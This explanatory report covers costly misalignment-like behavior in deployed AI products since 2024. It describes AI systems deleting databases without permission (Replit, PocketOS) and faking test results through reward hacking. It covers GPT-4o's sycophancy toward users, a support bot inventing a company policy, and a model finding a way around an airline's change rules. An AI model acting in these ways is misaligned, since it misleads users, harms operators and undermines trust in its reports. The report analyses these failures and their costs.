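# Commercially costly misalignment in deployed AI products since 2024

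## What counts as misalignment that costs a company money?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Researchers have studied misalignment mostly in experiments, but since 2024 the same kind of behavior has also appeared in commercial products. Chatbots have flattered their users, and customer-support bots have made up company rules. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands to do programming work, have faked test results and deleted data without permission. Some of these faults cost the seller money, which gave it a commercial reason to fix them. Others seem to increase use or revenue, which can give the seller a reason to leave them in place.

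### Misalignment, error, misuse and outage

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines misalignment as a difference between an AI system's goals and the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. Product failures rarely come with evidence about goals, so the looser term "misalignment-like behavior" suits them better. It means that a system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, whatever the cause and whether or not the system has goals.

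Several forms of costly misalignment recur. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. An invented policy is a nonexistent company rule that a support bot presents as real. An unauthorized action is a step an agent takes outside what its user or operator permitted. The operator is the business that builds a product on a model or runs an agent for its own purposes. Faked test results are a form of reward hacking, which can't be understood without first knowing how models are trained.

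Plain incapacity is easy to confuse with all of these. A model that cannot solve an equation has failed, but not because it was pursuing a different goal. A rough check is whether the system could have done what its operator wanted. Invented policies are borderline cases. In April 2025, the support bot for Cursor, a coding tool, told customers about a login rule that did not exist, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. The bot had no real rule to cite, which looks like incapacity, but it could presumably have said it did not know or passed the question to a person.

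In misuse, a human supplies the bad intent. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) class a deepfake used in a scam as misuse, even if the tool that generated it worked as designed. If an attacker manipulates a support chatbot into handing over an account, they class it as a security failure. This case is borderline because the attacker supplied the intent, but no operator meant the bot to give accounts to strangers.

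Most outages have nothing to do with misalignment. PocketOS, a rental-management platform, went down for 30 hours in 2026. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a coding agent had deleted the live database and every backup, though customers could have mistaken the outage for ordinary downtime. The entry attributes the deletion to a misread routine task, so the case is on the border between misalignment and incapacity.

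The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control, and the product faults discussed here span both.

### How training can teach the wrong behavior

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and reward signals score them. Each update makes higher-scoring responses more likely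 and lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines many signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

For chat, the score often comes from a second model. People compare two responses and pick the better one, and the developer fits a reward model $r$ so that the probability of preferring response A to response B rises with $r(A) - r(B)$. Training then maximizes

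$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference model. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference. For code, the score can come from unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected outputs.

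Both kinds of score only approximate what people want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that high scores go with real quality early in training, but that strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mostly on the surface features of a good answer. Suppose 80 of 100 users give a thumbs-up to praise for a weak business plan, and 55 to an honest critique of it. Training on those ratings makes the model more likely to give praise, regardless of how the business does.

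Tests have the same weakness, because a program that merely returns the answers the tests expect scores as well as one that solves the problem, and it can be much easier to write. Programmers call this special-casing. It is one kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers can measure it with impossible tasks, which have no honest solution, so any pass must be fake. When a model hacks its reward, the developer has rewarded the wrong thing, because the model is optimizing exactly what it was trained to optimize (*Countdown-Code*, 2026).

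The developer's last checks before release can have the same flaw. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their responses, which again measures what users like. If a bad version is released, the company can do a rollback, withdrawing the update and restoring an earlier version.

It is less certain how much of this explains any particular product failure. Wang and colleagues offer their general account as a hypothesis, and *Countdown-Code* notes that earlier studies leave open whether reinforcement learning creates the hacks or brings out a tendency already latent after pretraining and fine-tuning. Reward signals also don't explain everything, since an agent can delete a database only if someone gave it the access to do so. Outsiders usually cannot tell the causes apart, and even OpenAI, which can inspect its own training, said only that a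 thumbs-up signal had "likely" amplified ChatGPT's flattery.

### Who pays, and how well anyone knows

A private cost is the harm that falls on the company selling the product. An external cost is the harm that falls on people who are neither the seller nor its customers. When a coding agent wipes a rental platform's records, the travelers who lose their reservations bear an external cost. The platform is the seller's customer, so its own loss is neither kind of cost, and it becomes a private cost only if the platform gets a refund, sues or cancels.

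Refunds and repair are the most concrete private cost. They tend to become public when one affected customer describes what happened, so outsiders get only that customer's account and, at best, the amount of that customer's bill. Only the vendor has the total across all customers.

Lost subscribers probably matter more to a subscription business, but the evidence on them is the weakest. Companies rarely publish churn, the share of customers who leave in a given period, and a published figure would still combine the effect of one bad week with those of price changes and rival launches. The AI Incident Database entry on the Cursor bot, which is based on three press reports, states only that the episode "reportedly" led to cancellations and gives no count.

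Engineering time shows up in companies' own post-mortems. OpenAI dated each step of its April 2025 rollback, which took about 24 hours, but gave no staff hours or sum of money. A system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and known faults, can establish that the developer knew of a fault, but it isn't a record of what the fault cost. Companies that delay or cancel products announce the decision and often a reason, but the revenue they gave up remains a guess.

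Legal liability is well documented when a court rules or approves a settlement, but often not documented at all when the parties settle in private. One of the large documented sums in AI has nothing to do with misalignment. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy case in Illinois and switched off face recognition on Facebook within a year of the court's approval.

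Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings add little information about AI incidents. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. They seemed to disclose mainly risks whose costs they would bear themselves. They disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms such as disinformation, which fall on the public at large and rarely give individuals a legal claim.

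This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers disclosures, not costs. An undisclosed risk may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have left the cost out. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database is one of two public collections that most counts of AI incidents rely on. Contributors submit reports, mainly news articles, and human editors decide which incidents qualify. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not decide whether the allegations are true.

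Editors normally exclude routine downtime, ordinary customer inconvenience, and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting. A faked test that a programmer catches before release would therefore usually not count, even if it wasted hours of work. A search by category can also miss relevant cases. For example, a machine classifier filed the Cursor case under misinformation, so it might not appear in a search for system failures.

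The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, runs the other collection. Its monitor is almost entirely automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated stories. Language models also write the summaries, including the one for PocketOS. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The monitor adds coverage to an event for four days, after which a new article is likely to become a separate entry.

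Raw incident totals are unreliable, partly because some kinds of harm are more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database against 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. They describe the filters a case must pass to be counted: someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then a database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers passes most easily. The deletion of a company's database in seconds is likely to pass every filter, but the case of a customer who believes an invented policy and gives up on a refund stops at the first or second.

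Shaffer Shane and colleagues give some idea of what the news misses. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system appeared to act against its users' or operators' intentions or to conceal something. In six months, one website yielded nearly half as many incidents as the AI Incident Database lists for all years. The comparison is loose because they required clear evidence of the behavior rather than of harm, and people who post screenshots on X are not a random sample of customers.

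None of these counts yields a failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues note that a rising count can reflect more reporting, more use or more harm per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public attention inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, while incidents are reported less as they become routine, and suggests that underreporting is by far the larger effect. Developers could settle much of this from their internal records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyze those records. New reporting laws will not change that soon. The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities, who have no duty to publish the reports, and California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious incidents.

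### Four of the main cases

| Date | Product | Behavior | Reported cost | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o update) | Sycophancy | No sum; update withdrawn within days | Rollback; OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests before release |
| April 2025 | Cursor support bot | Invented policy | Cancellations, number unknown (AI Incident Database) | None on record there |
| July 2025 | Replit coding agent | Unauthorized deletion of a customer's database | No sum | Update to the agent (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) |
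| 2026 | Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, at PocketOS | Deletion of the live database and backups | 30-hour outage and data loss for the customer (OECD); vendor's cost unknown | None on record there |

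## What does it cost when a support bot invents a company policy?

The Cursor case began in mid-April 2025, when a software bug logged programmers out of Cursor when they switched computers. Nobody had told them why, so some wrote to customer support.

"Sam" replied by email that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature", according to eWeek. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) adds that the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. No such policy existed. Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, had not told its customers that Sam was a bot.

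A real one-device rule would have seriously restricted the many programmers who move between a desktop and a laptop all day. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) recounts that a user called BrokenToasterOven described the exchange on Reddit. The story then spread to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users called the rule "asinine" and said they would cancel.

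The company took about three hours to correct the bot's claim, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that Cursor had "no such policy", that customers could use as many machines as they liked, and that the mistake came from "a front-line AI support bot". He later traced the logouts to a security update. The company fixed the bug and began labeling AI-written support replies. eWeek reported refunds to "affected users", though Truell mentioned refunding only the user who had complained.

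### How many customers left

Some customers cancelled, but reports differ on how widespread the cancellations were. Goldman opens with "a wave of cancellations" but cites only reports of users cancelling. CX Network says many threatened to leave and some had already left, while eWeek mentions only threats. None gives a number, and Cursor did not answer Goldman's request for comment.

Customers' reasons for leaving are also unclear. The logouts were already a nuisance before Sam, the support bot, replied. Customers who believed Sam's email had good reason to cancel, at least until the correction, and those who saw the correction could still resent having mistaken a bot for a person. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, put much of the blame on that mistaken impression. The company chose to give the bot a human name, so any loss caused by that choice is not a cost of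 misalignment.

Goldman names only one customer who left, and she had yet another reason. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare startup, kept hitting an error in Cursor's agent, and support sent her the same canned reply several times. She suspected that AI had written it. Her case suggests that a support bot can also lose customers by failing to solve their problems, even if it doesn't invent a policy.

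The losses were probably small. A thousand cancellations of Cursor's standard paid plan, then $20 a month, would have cost the company $240,000 a year, about 0.24% of the $100 million in annual revenue that Goldman reported.

### Anysphere's growth afterwards

Cursor's revenue rose very fast over the following year. On June 6, 2025, seven weeks after Goldman's article, the company's *Series C and Scale* (2025) reported more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025) reported that the figure had passed $1 billion by November 13. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts it at $2 billion in April 2026. It also reports that SpaceX agreed that month either to buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or to pay it $10 billion for joint work. Also in 2026, a coding agent running in Cursor deleted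 PocketOS's database.

The rise from $100 million to $500 million is less steep than it looks. Goldman reports that the company had already passed $100 million but does not say when, so some of the rise probably came before the incident.

The growth makes one thing very unlikely, namely that the invented policy did lasting damage on a scale that mattered to the business. It cannot rule out a smaller loss. If $R$ is revenue at the start of a period, $c$ the share lost to churn and $N$ the revenue from new and expanding customers, then revenue at the end of the period is

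$$R(1 - c) + N$$

When $N$ is several times $R$, a bad week barely shows in the revenue figures. If the episode had permanently driven away 5% of a $100 million business, the company would still have announced "over $500 million" in June, because a $5 million loss is too small to change the rounded figure. No one can observe how fast Cursor would have grown with a better support bot. New customers were coming for the coding tool, and most had probably never written to support.

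Cursor also kept using AI for support. In an undated thread on its forum, *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, a user complains that every support address returned an AI reply. Another post advises explicitly asking for human review and warns that this may take a few exchanges. In December 2025, Truell told a conference that an internal AI help desk was handling 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). The company probably would not have extended AI support to its own staff if it had concluded that such support cost more than it saved.

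Other operators went further than labeling. CX Network reports that the delivery firm DPD disabled the AI part of its chat system after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticizing the company. Goldman reports that in February 2025 the payments company Klarna backed away from replacing all its human service agents, after complaints about false answers from its chatbot. Labeling is much cheaper than either step. It warns customers to check the answers but doesn't make them more accurate.

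### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

A customer who relies on a false answer can also sue. The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. All sums in it are in Canadian dollars.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to Air Canada's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel.

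Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on November 17. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot, but the airline still refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

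Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it, reasoning that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a bot.

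Rivers also rejected the airline's other defenses. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust that page over the chatbot, or check one part of a site against another. It also invoked its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, but did not submit the relevant part. Finally, it claimed credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt had not accepted.

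Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, which he put at $380 each way before taxes and charges. He awarded $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. Two of the decision's sums are each $10 off, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, and with correct addition the damages come to $670.88.

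The case is better evidence about liability than about AI. The chat took place 15 months before the ruling and almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its bot worked, so it could have been a language model or a scripted system repeating an employee's mistake. Rivers's reasoning did not depend on which it was, which is why the decision matters to operators of newer bots. But a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. An operator that submits its contract, or warns that its bot's answers may be wrong, might have a better case that the customer was unreasonable to rely on the bot.

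This kind of liability is a weak deterrent unless many customers make claims. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for over a year for less than $900. Suppose a bot gives the same false answer to 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $650, and one in a hundred claims and wins what Moffatt won. The operator pays about $8,000, while the customers together lose $650,000. A subscription business like Cursor also risks losing the other 990 customers. An airline with few competitors on a route risks less, and a public body may risk nothing if the people it serves can't go elsewhere. For example, CX Network mentions a chatbot sponsored by New York City that advised small businesses to do things that city regulations forbid.

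### Why a bot makes up a rule

Anysphere published no analysis of Sam's reply, and the AI Incident Database lists the developer of the underlying model as unknown. But the general mechanism is fairly well understood and fits the facts.

A customer reported that switching to one machine regularly ended the session on another. The cause was a side effect of a recent security update, and the company was still investigating it when the story spread, so the bot's reference material almost certainly did not cover it. Support emails in a language model's training text often explain this kind of pattern by citing a device limit, because many software licenses and streaming services have one. "One device per subscription" was therefore a sensible guess. A new human employee might have made the same guess, but would probably have asked a colleague before telling customers it was company policy.

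Later training can strengthen the tendency to guess. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an admission that the model does not know, and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the model's guess is right with probability $p$, guessing has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$, which beats admitting ignorance whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for mistakes ($c = 0$), any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With $c = 4$, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Customer ratings can be worse than a grader with no penalty, because a customer who rates a confident reply immediately has not yet found out that it is false.

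This also explains why the error recurred. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* notes that Sam gave the same fabricated rule to several users. A model asked the same question with the same information missing will tend to invent the same answer. Customers who compared their emails would have found that they matched, which is normally good evidence that a policy is real.

Sam's reply is a borderline case of misalignment because nobody outside Anysphere knows whether the bot could have passed the question to a person. If it could, and the model had learned to give a complete answer rather than an honest one, "misalignment-like" is a fair description. If the bot had no way to hand over a question, or had instructions to resolve every ticket by itself, the fault lies mostly with the product's design.

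An operator can give the bot the company's written policies and have it refuse to state any rule they do not contain. CX Network recommends monitoring and a clear path to human agents. Links to the policy are a weak safeguard on their own, as the Air Canada case illustrates, because few customers will open a page to check an answer they already have.

### A bot that gets around a real rule

A support bot can also err in the customer's favor. Anthropic described an example when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In τ²-bench, a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents under a written policy, one scenario has a distressed customer asking an airline to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids changes to such bookings, so the benchmark counts a refusal as correct. But the policy does allow upgrades to a higher cabin, where flights can be changed,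 so Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights.

The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as the kind of creative problem solving its testers valued, but added that finding a way around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

Both descriptions are reasonable, because the customer and the operator wanted different things. Every step complied with the written policy, and the customer would have paid the difference in fare. But airlines sell basic economy cheaply because it is inflexible, and a bot that shows every customer how to get around the restrictions undermines the reason for selling two kinds of ticket. For the operator, this is a clearer case of misalignment-like behavior than Sam's email, since the model could easily have given the refusal that the policy's writers wanted.

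No airline lost money, because the customer and the booking were both simulated. A real airline could close the loophole by adding one line to its policy, but only after finding it. Cursor learned of its invented rule within hours because the rule angered customers, but a traveler who gets a forbidden flight change has no reason to complain.

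## Why did OpenAI withdraw the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. Users had complained almost immediately about the model's flattery, even though people have little reason to report flattery as a fault.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better problem solving in science and mathematics, better timing in saving memories, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he also conceded that the model still "glazes too much" (praises people excessively) and said a fix was coming.

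OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. By then, Altman had called the last couple of updates "too sycophant-y and annoying". Fortune reported that he announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day.

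OpenAI did not publish the wording it changed on Sunday. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the change. The old prompt allegedly instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

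The replies that users posted ranged from silly to dangerous. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a Reddit user who proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "genius", and the user reported that it recommended investing $30,000. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects worse examples. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted the user was a divine messenger. Users chose which replies to post, so the examples show how bad the flattery could get but not how common it was.

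### How the reward signals shifted

On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the remaining $1-w$, the total scores are

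$$\text{candid: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The flattering reply scores higher when $0.6 + 0.3w > 0.8 - 0.3w$, which means $w > \tfrac{1}{3}$. With the same two replies and the same user opinions of them, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66 when user feedback has a weight of 0.2, but loses by 0.65 to 0.75 when the weight is 0.5.

OpenAI also said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The same numbers can produce that result too. If user feedback has a weight of 0.3 and the primary signal 0.7, the candid reply still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. If a third signal, perhaps for up-to-date facts, then takes 0.2 of the primary signal's weight and scores both replies equally, the flattering reply wins, because the original two signals now give it 0.57 and the candid reply 0.55. The third signal has nothing to do with flattery and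 would have been harmless without the thumbs data, so testing the two changes separately would have revealed no problem with either.

Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely, not certain, but small differences in score can still have large effects. Under the training formula given earlier, the trained model's odds of flattering are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the flattering reply's lead in total score. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the reference model writes the two replies equally often, the trained model flatters 27% of the time at $w = 0.25$, where the flattering reply trails by 0.05. At $w = 0.5$, where that reply leads by 0.1, the model flatters 88% of the time.

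OpenAI has published neither its actual weights nor the formula it uses, so outsiders cannot check the explanation. It has some support from inside the company. Employees told the New York Times that the teams that analyzed the update found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law.

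It is less clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, described such ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI may have used them before in another form or with less weight.

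At least two other factors may have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which fits Pliny's claim. OpenAI also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The system prompt was the easiest of these to fix, but The Decoder (2025) quotes former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as suggesting that prompting cannot undo sycophancy that training has built into a model. That may be why OpenAI fully rolled back the update the next day.

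### Why the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The ones that tested behavior "generally looked good". OpenAI could block a release based on its safety evaluations, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a launch.

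In spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a new model and judge its behavior against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act. OpenAI also runs A/B tests on a small number of users to compare versions of a model by ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage.

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly required models to avoid it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. It could easily have found a test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

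*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Engineers had built many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. One version, later called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

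HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the people who made the decision could have known that the problem was sycophancy, not just that something felt odd.

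OpenAI presented the decision to launch the update as a choice between good metrics and some testers' subjective impressions. The metrics were hard to overrule because OpenAI's rules did not yet treat an unpleasant personality as a formal reason to block a launch. They also measured something the company wanted. By the time Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

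The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to evaluate it. A good result confirmed that the training had worked but gave very little evidence about whether OpenAI had trained for the right thing.

Small tests also tend to miss rare, embarrassing replies. Suppose one user in 100,000 gets an answer so absurd that they post it online. A test on 50,000 users would probably produce no such post. A release to the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week would produce about 5,000, and a few dozen would be enough to cause a scandal.

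The timing of feedback probably mattered as well. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, which can change. When Goldman asked for comments on an outline, for example, ChatGPT called her material "a game-changer". She admits that this felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

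Georgetown Law's brief points instead to OpenAI's cutbacks on safety, citing the breakup of a safety team in May 2024, the departure of many safety researchers and a report that the company had shortened its safety testing. These cutbacks may explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test, but they don't explain the launch very well, because the company's reviewers noticed the problem before the launch. More testing would have helped only if OpenAI had given the results more weight than the A/B test.

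### The version that replaced it

OpenAI replaced HH with the version it had released in late March, which staff called GG. The company described GG's responses as "more balanced." But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, which included GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

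There had been signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish which version these people were using. GG came out only on March 27, so some of the emails may have been about its predecessor.

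If GG was already too flattering, the new thumbs signal can explain only why HH was worse, because OpenAI said it introduced the signal with the April update. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, and human raters in ordinary preference training can also favor agreeable answers. So part of the problem probably began earlier and developed more gradually than OpenAI's account of one bad update suggests.

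The GPT-4o that users got back in late April differed at least somewhat from the one they had used in March. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) that it had also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, and that such changes have a more limited effect than changes in training.

The rollback left some sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI scored models for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, nearly three times the 0.052 that the main GPT-5 chat model scored a few months later. OpenAI didn't publish a score for HH, the withdrawn update, so no one outside the company can say how much sycophancy the rollback removed.

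### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in its two public explanations. The most important were to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behavior block a launch even when the A/B test results looked good.

There is good evidence that OpenAI carried out the first promise for GPT-5. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. It then measured sycophancy on the fixed messages and in early A/B tests, where sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. When OpenAI made GPT-5's tone warmer later that August, it said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*.

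One weakness of these results is that OpenAI did not say whether the grader that scored sycophancy in training was independent of the one that measured it afterwards. If the two were similar, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader recognizes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned Goldman before GPT-5 came out that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

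After GPT-5, OpenAI's published testing moved toward more serious harms. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations in which users show signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that between the August and October versions of the model, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health. OpenAI had built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores don't represent ordinary use. In 2026 it added long conversations with simulated users, which can reveal problems that a single reply does not.

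However, OpenAI stopped publishing separate sycophancy scores. None appears in the safety results of its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT models of August 2026. A model can do well on the newer tests and still praise a weak business plan. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy test internally.

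The promise to block launches is harder to assess. None of those cards mentions a version that OpenAI held back because of its personality, but a version that never launched would probably not have a card. The cards do show that several models launched despite worse scores. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance. The GPT-5.6 model released in August 2026 did significantly worse than the previous version in simulated conversations about self-harm, where the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in bad responses during online tests, and that it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

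As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring online result than to a warning from another test. The newer online tests are better because they check for harmful replies, not just for replies that users like. But they are weak at detecting rare harms, and OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that they have wide error bars. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, an A/B test with 50,000 conversations would contain about five such cases. If a worse model raised that number to eight, the increase would be indistinguishable from chance.

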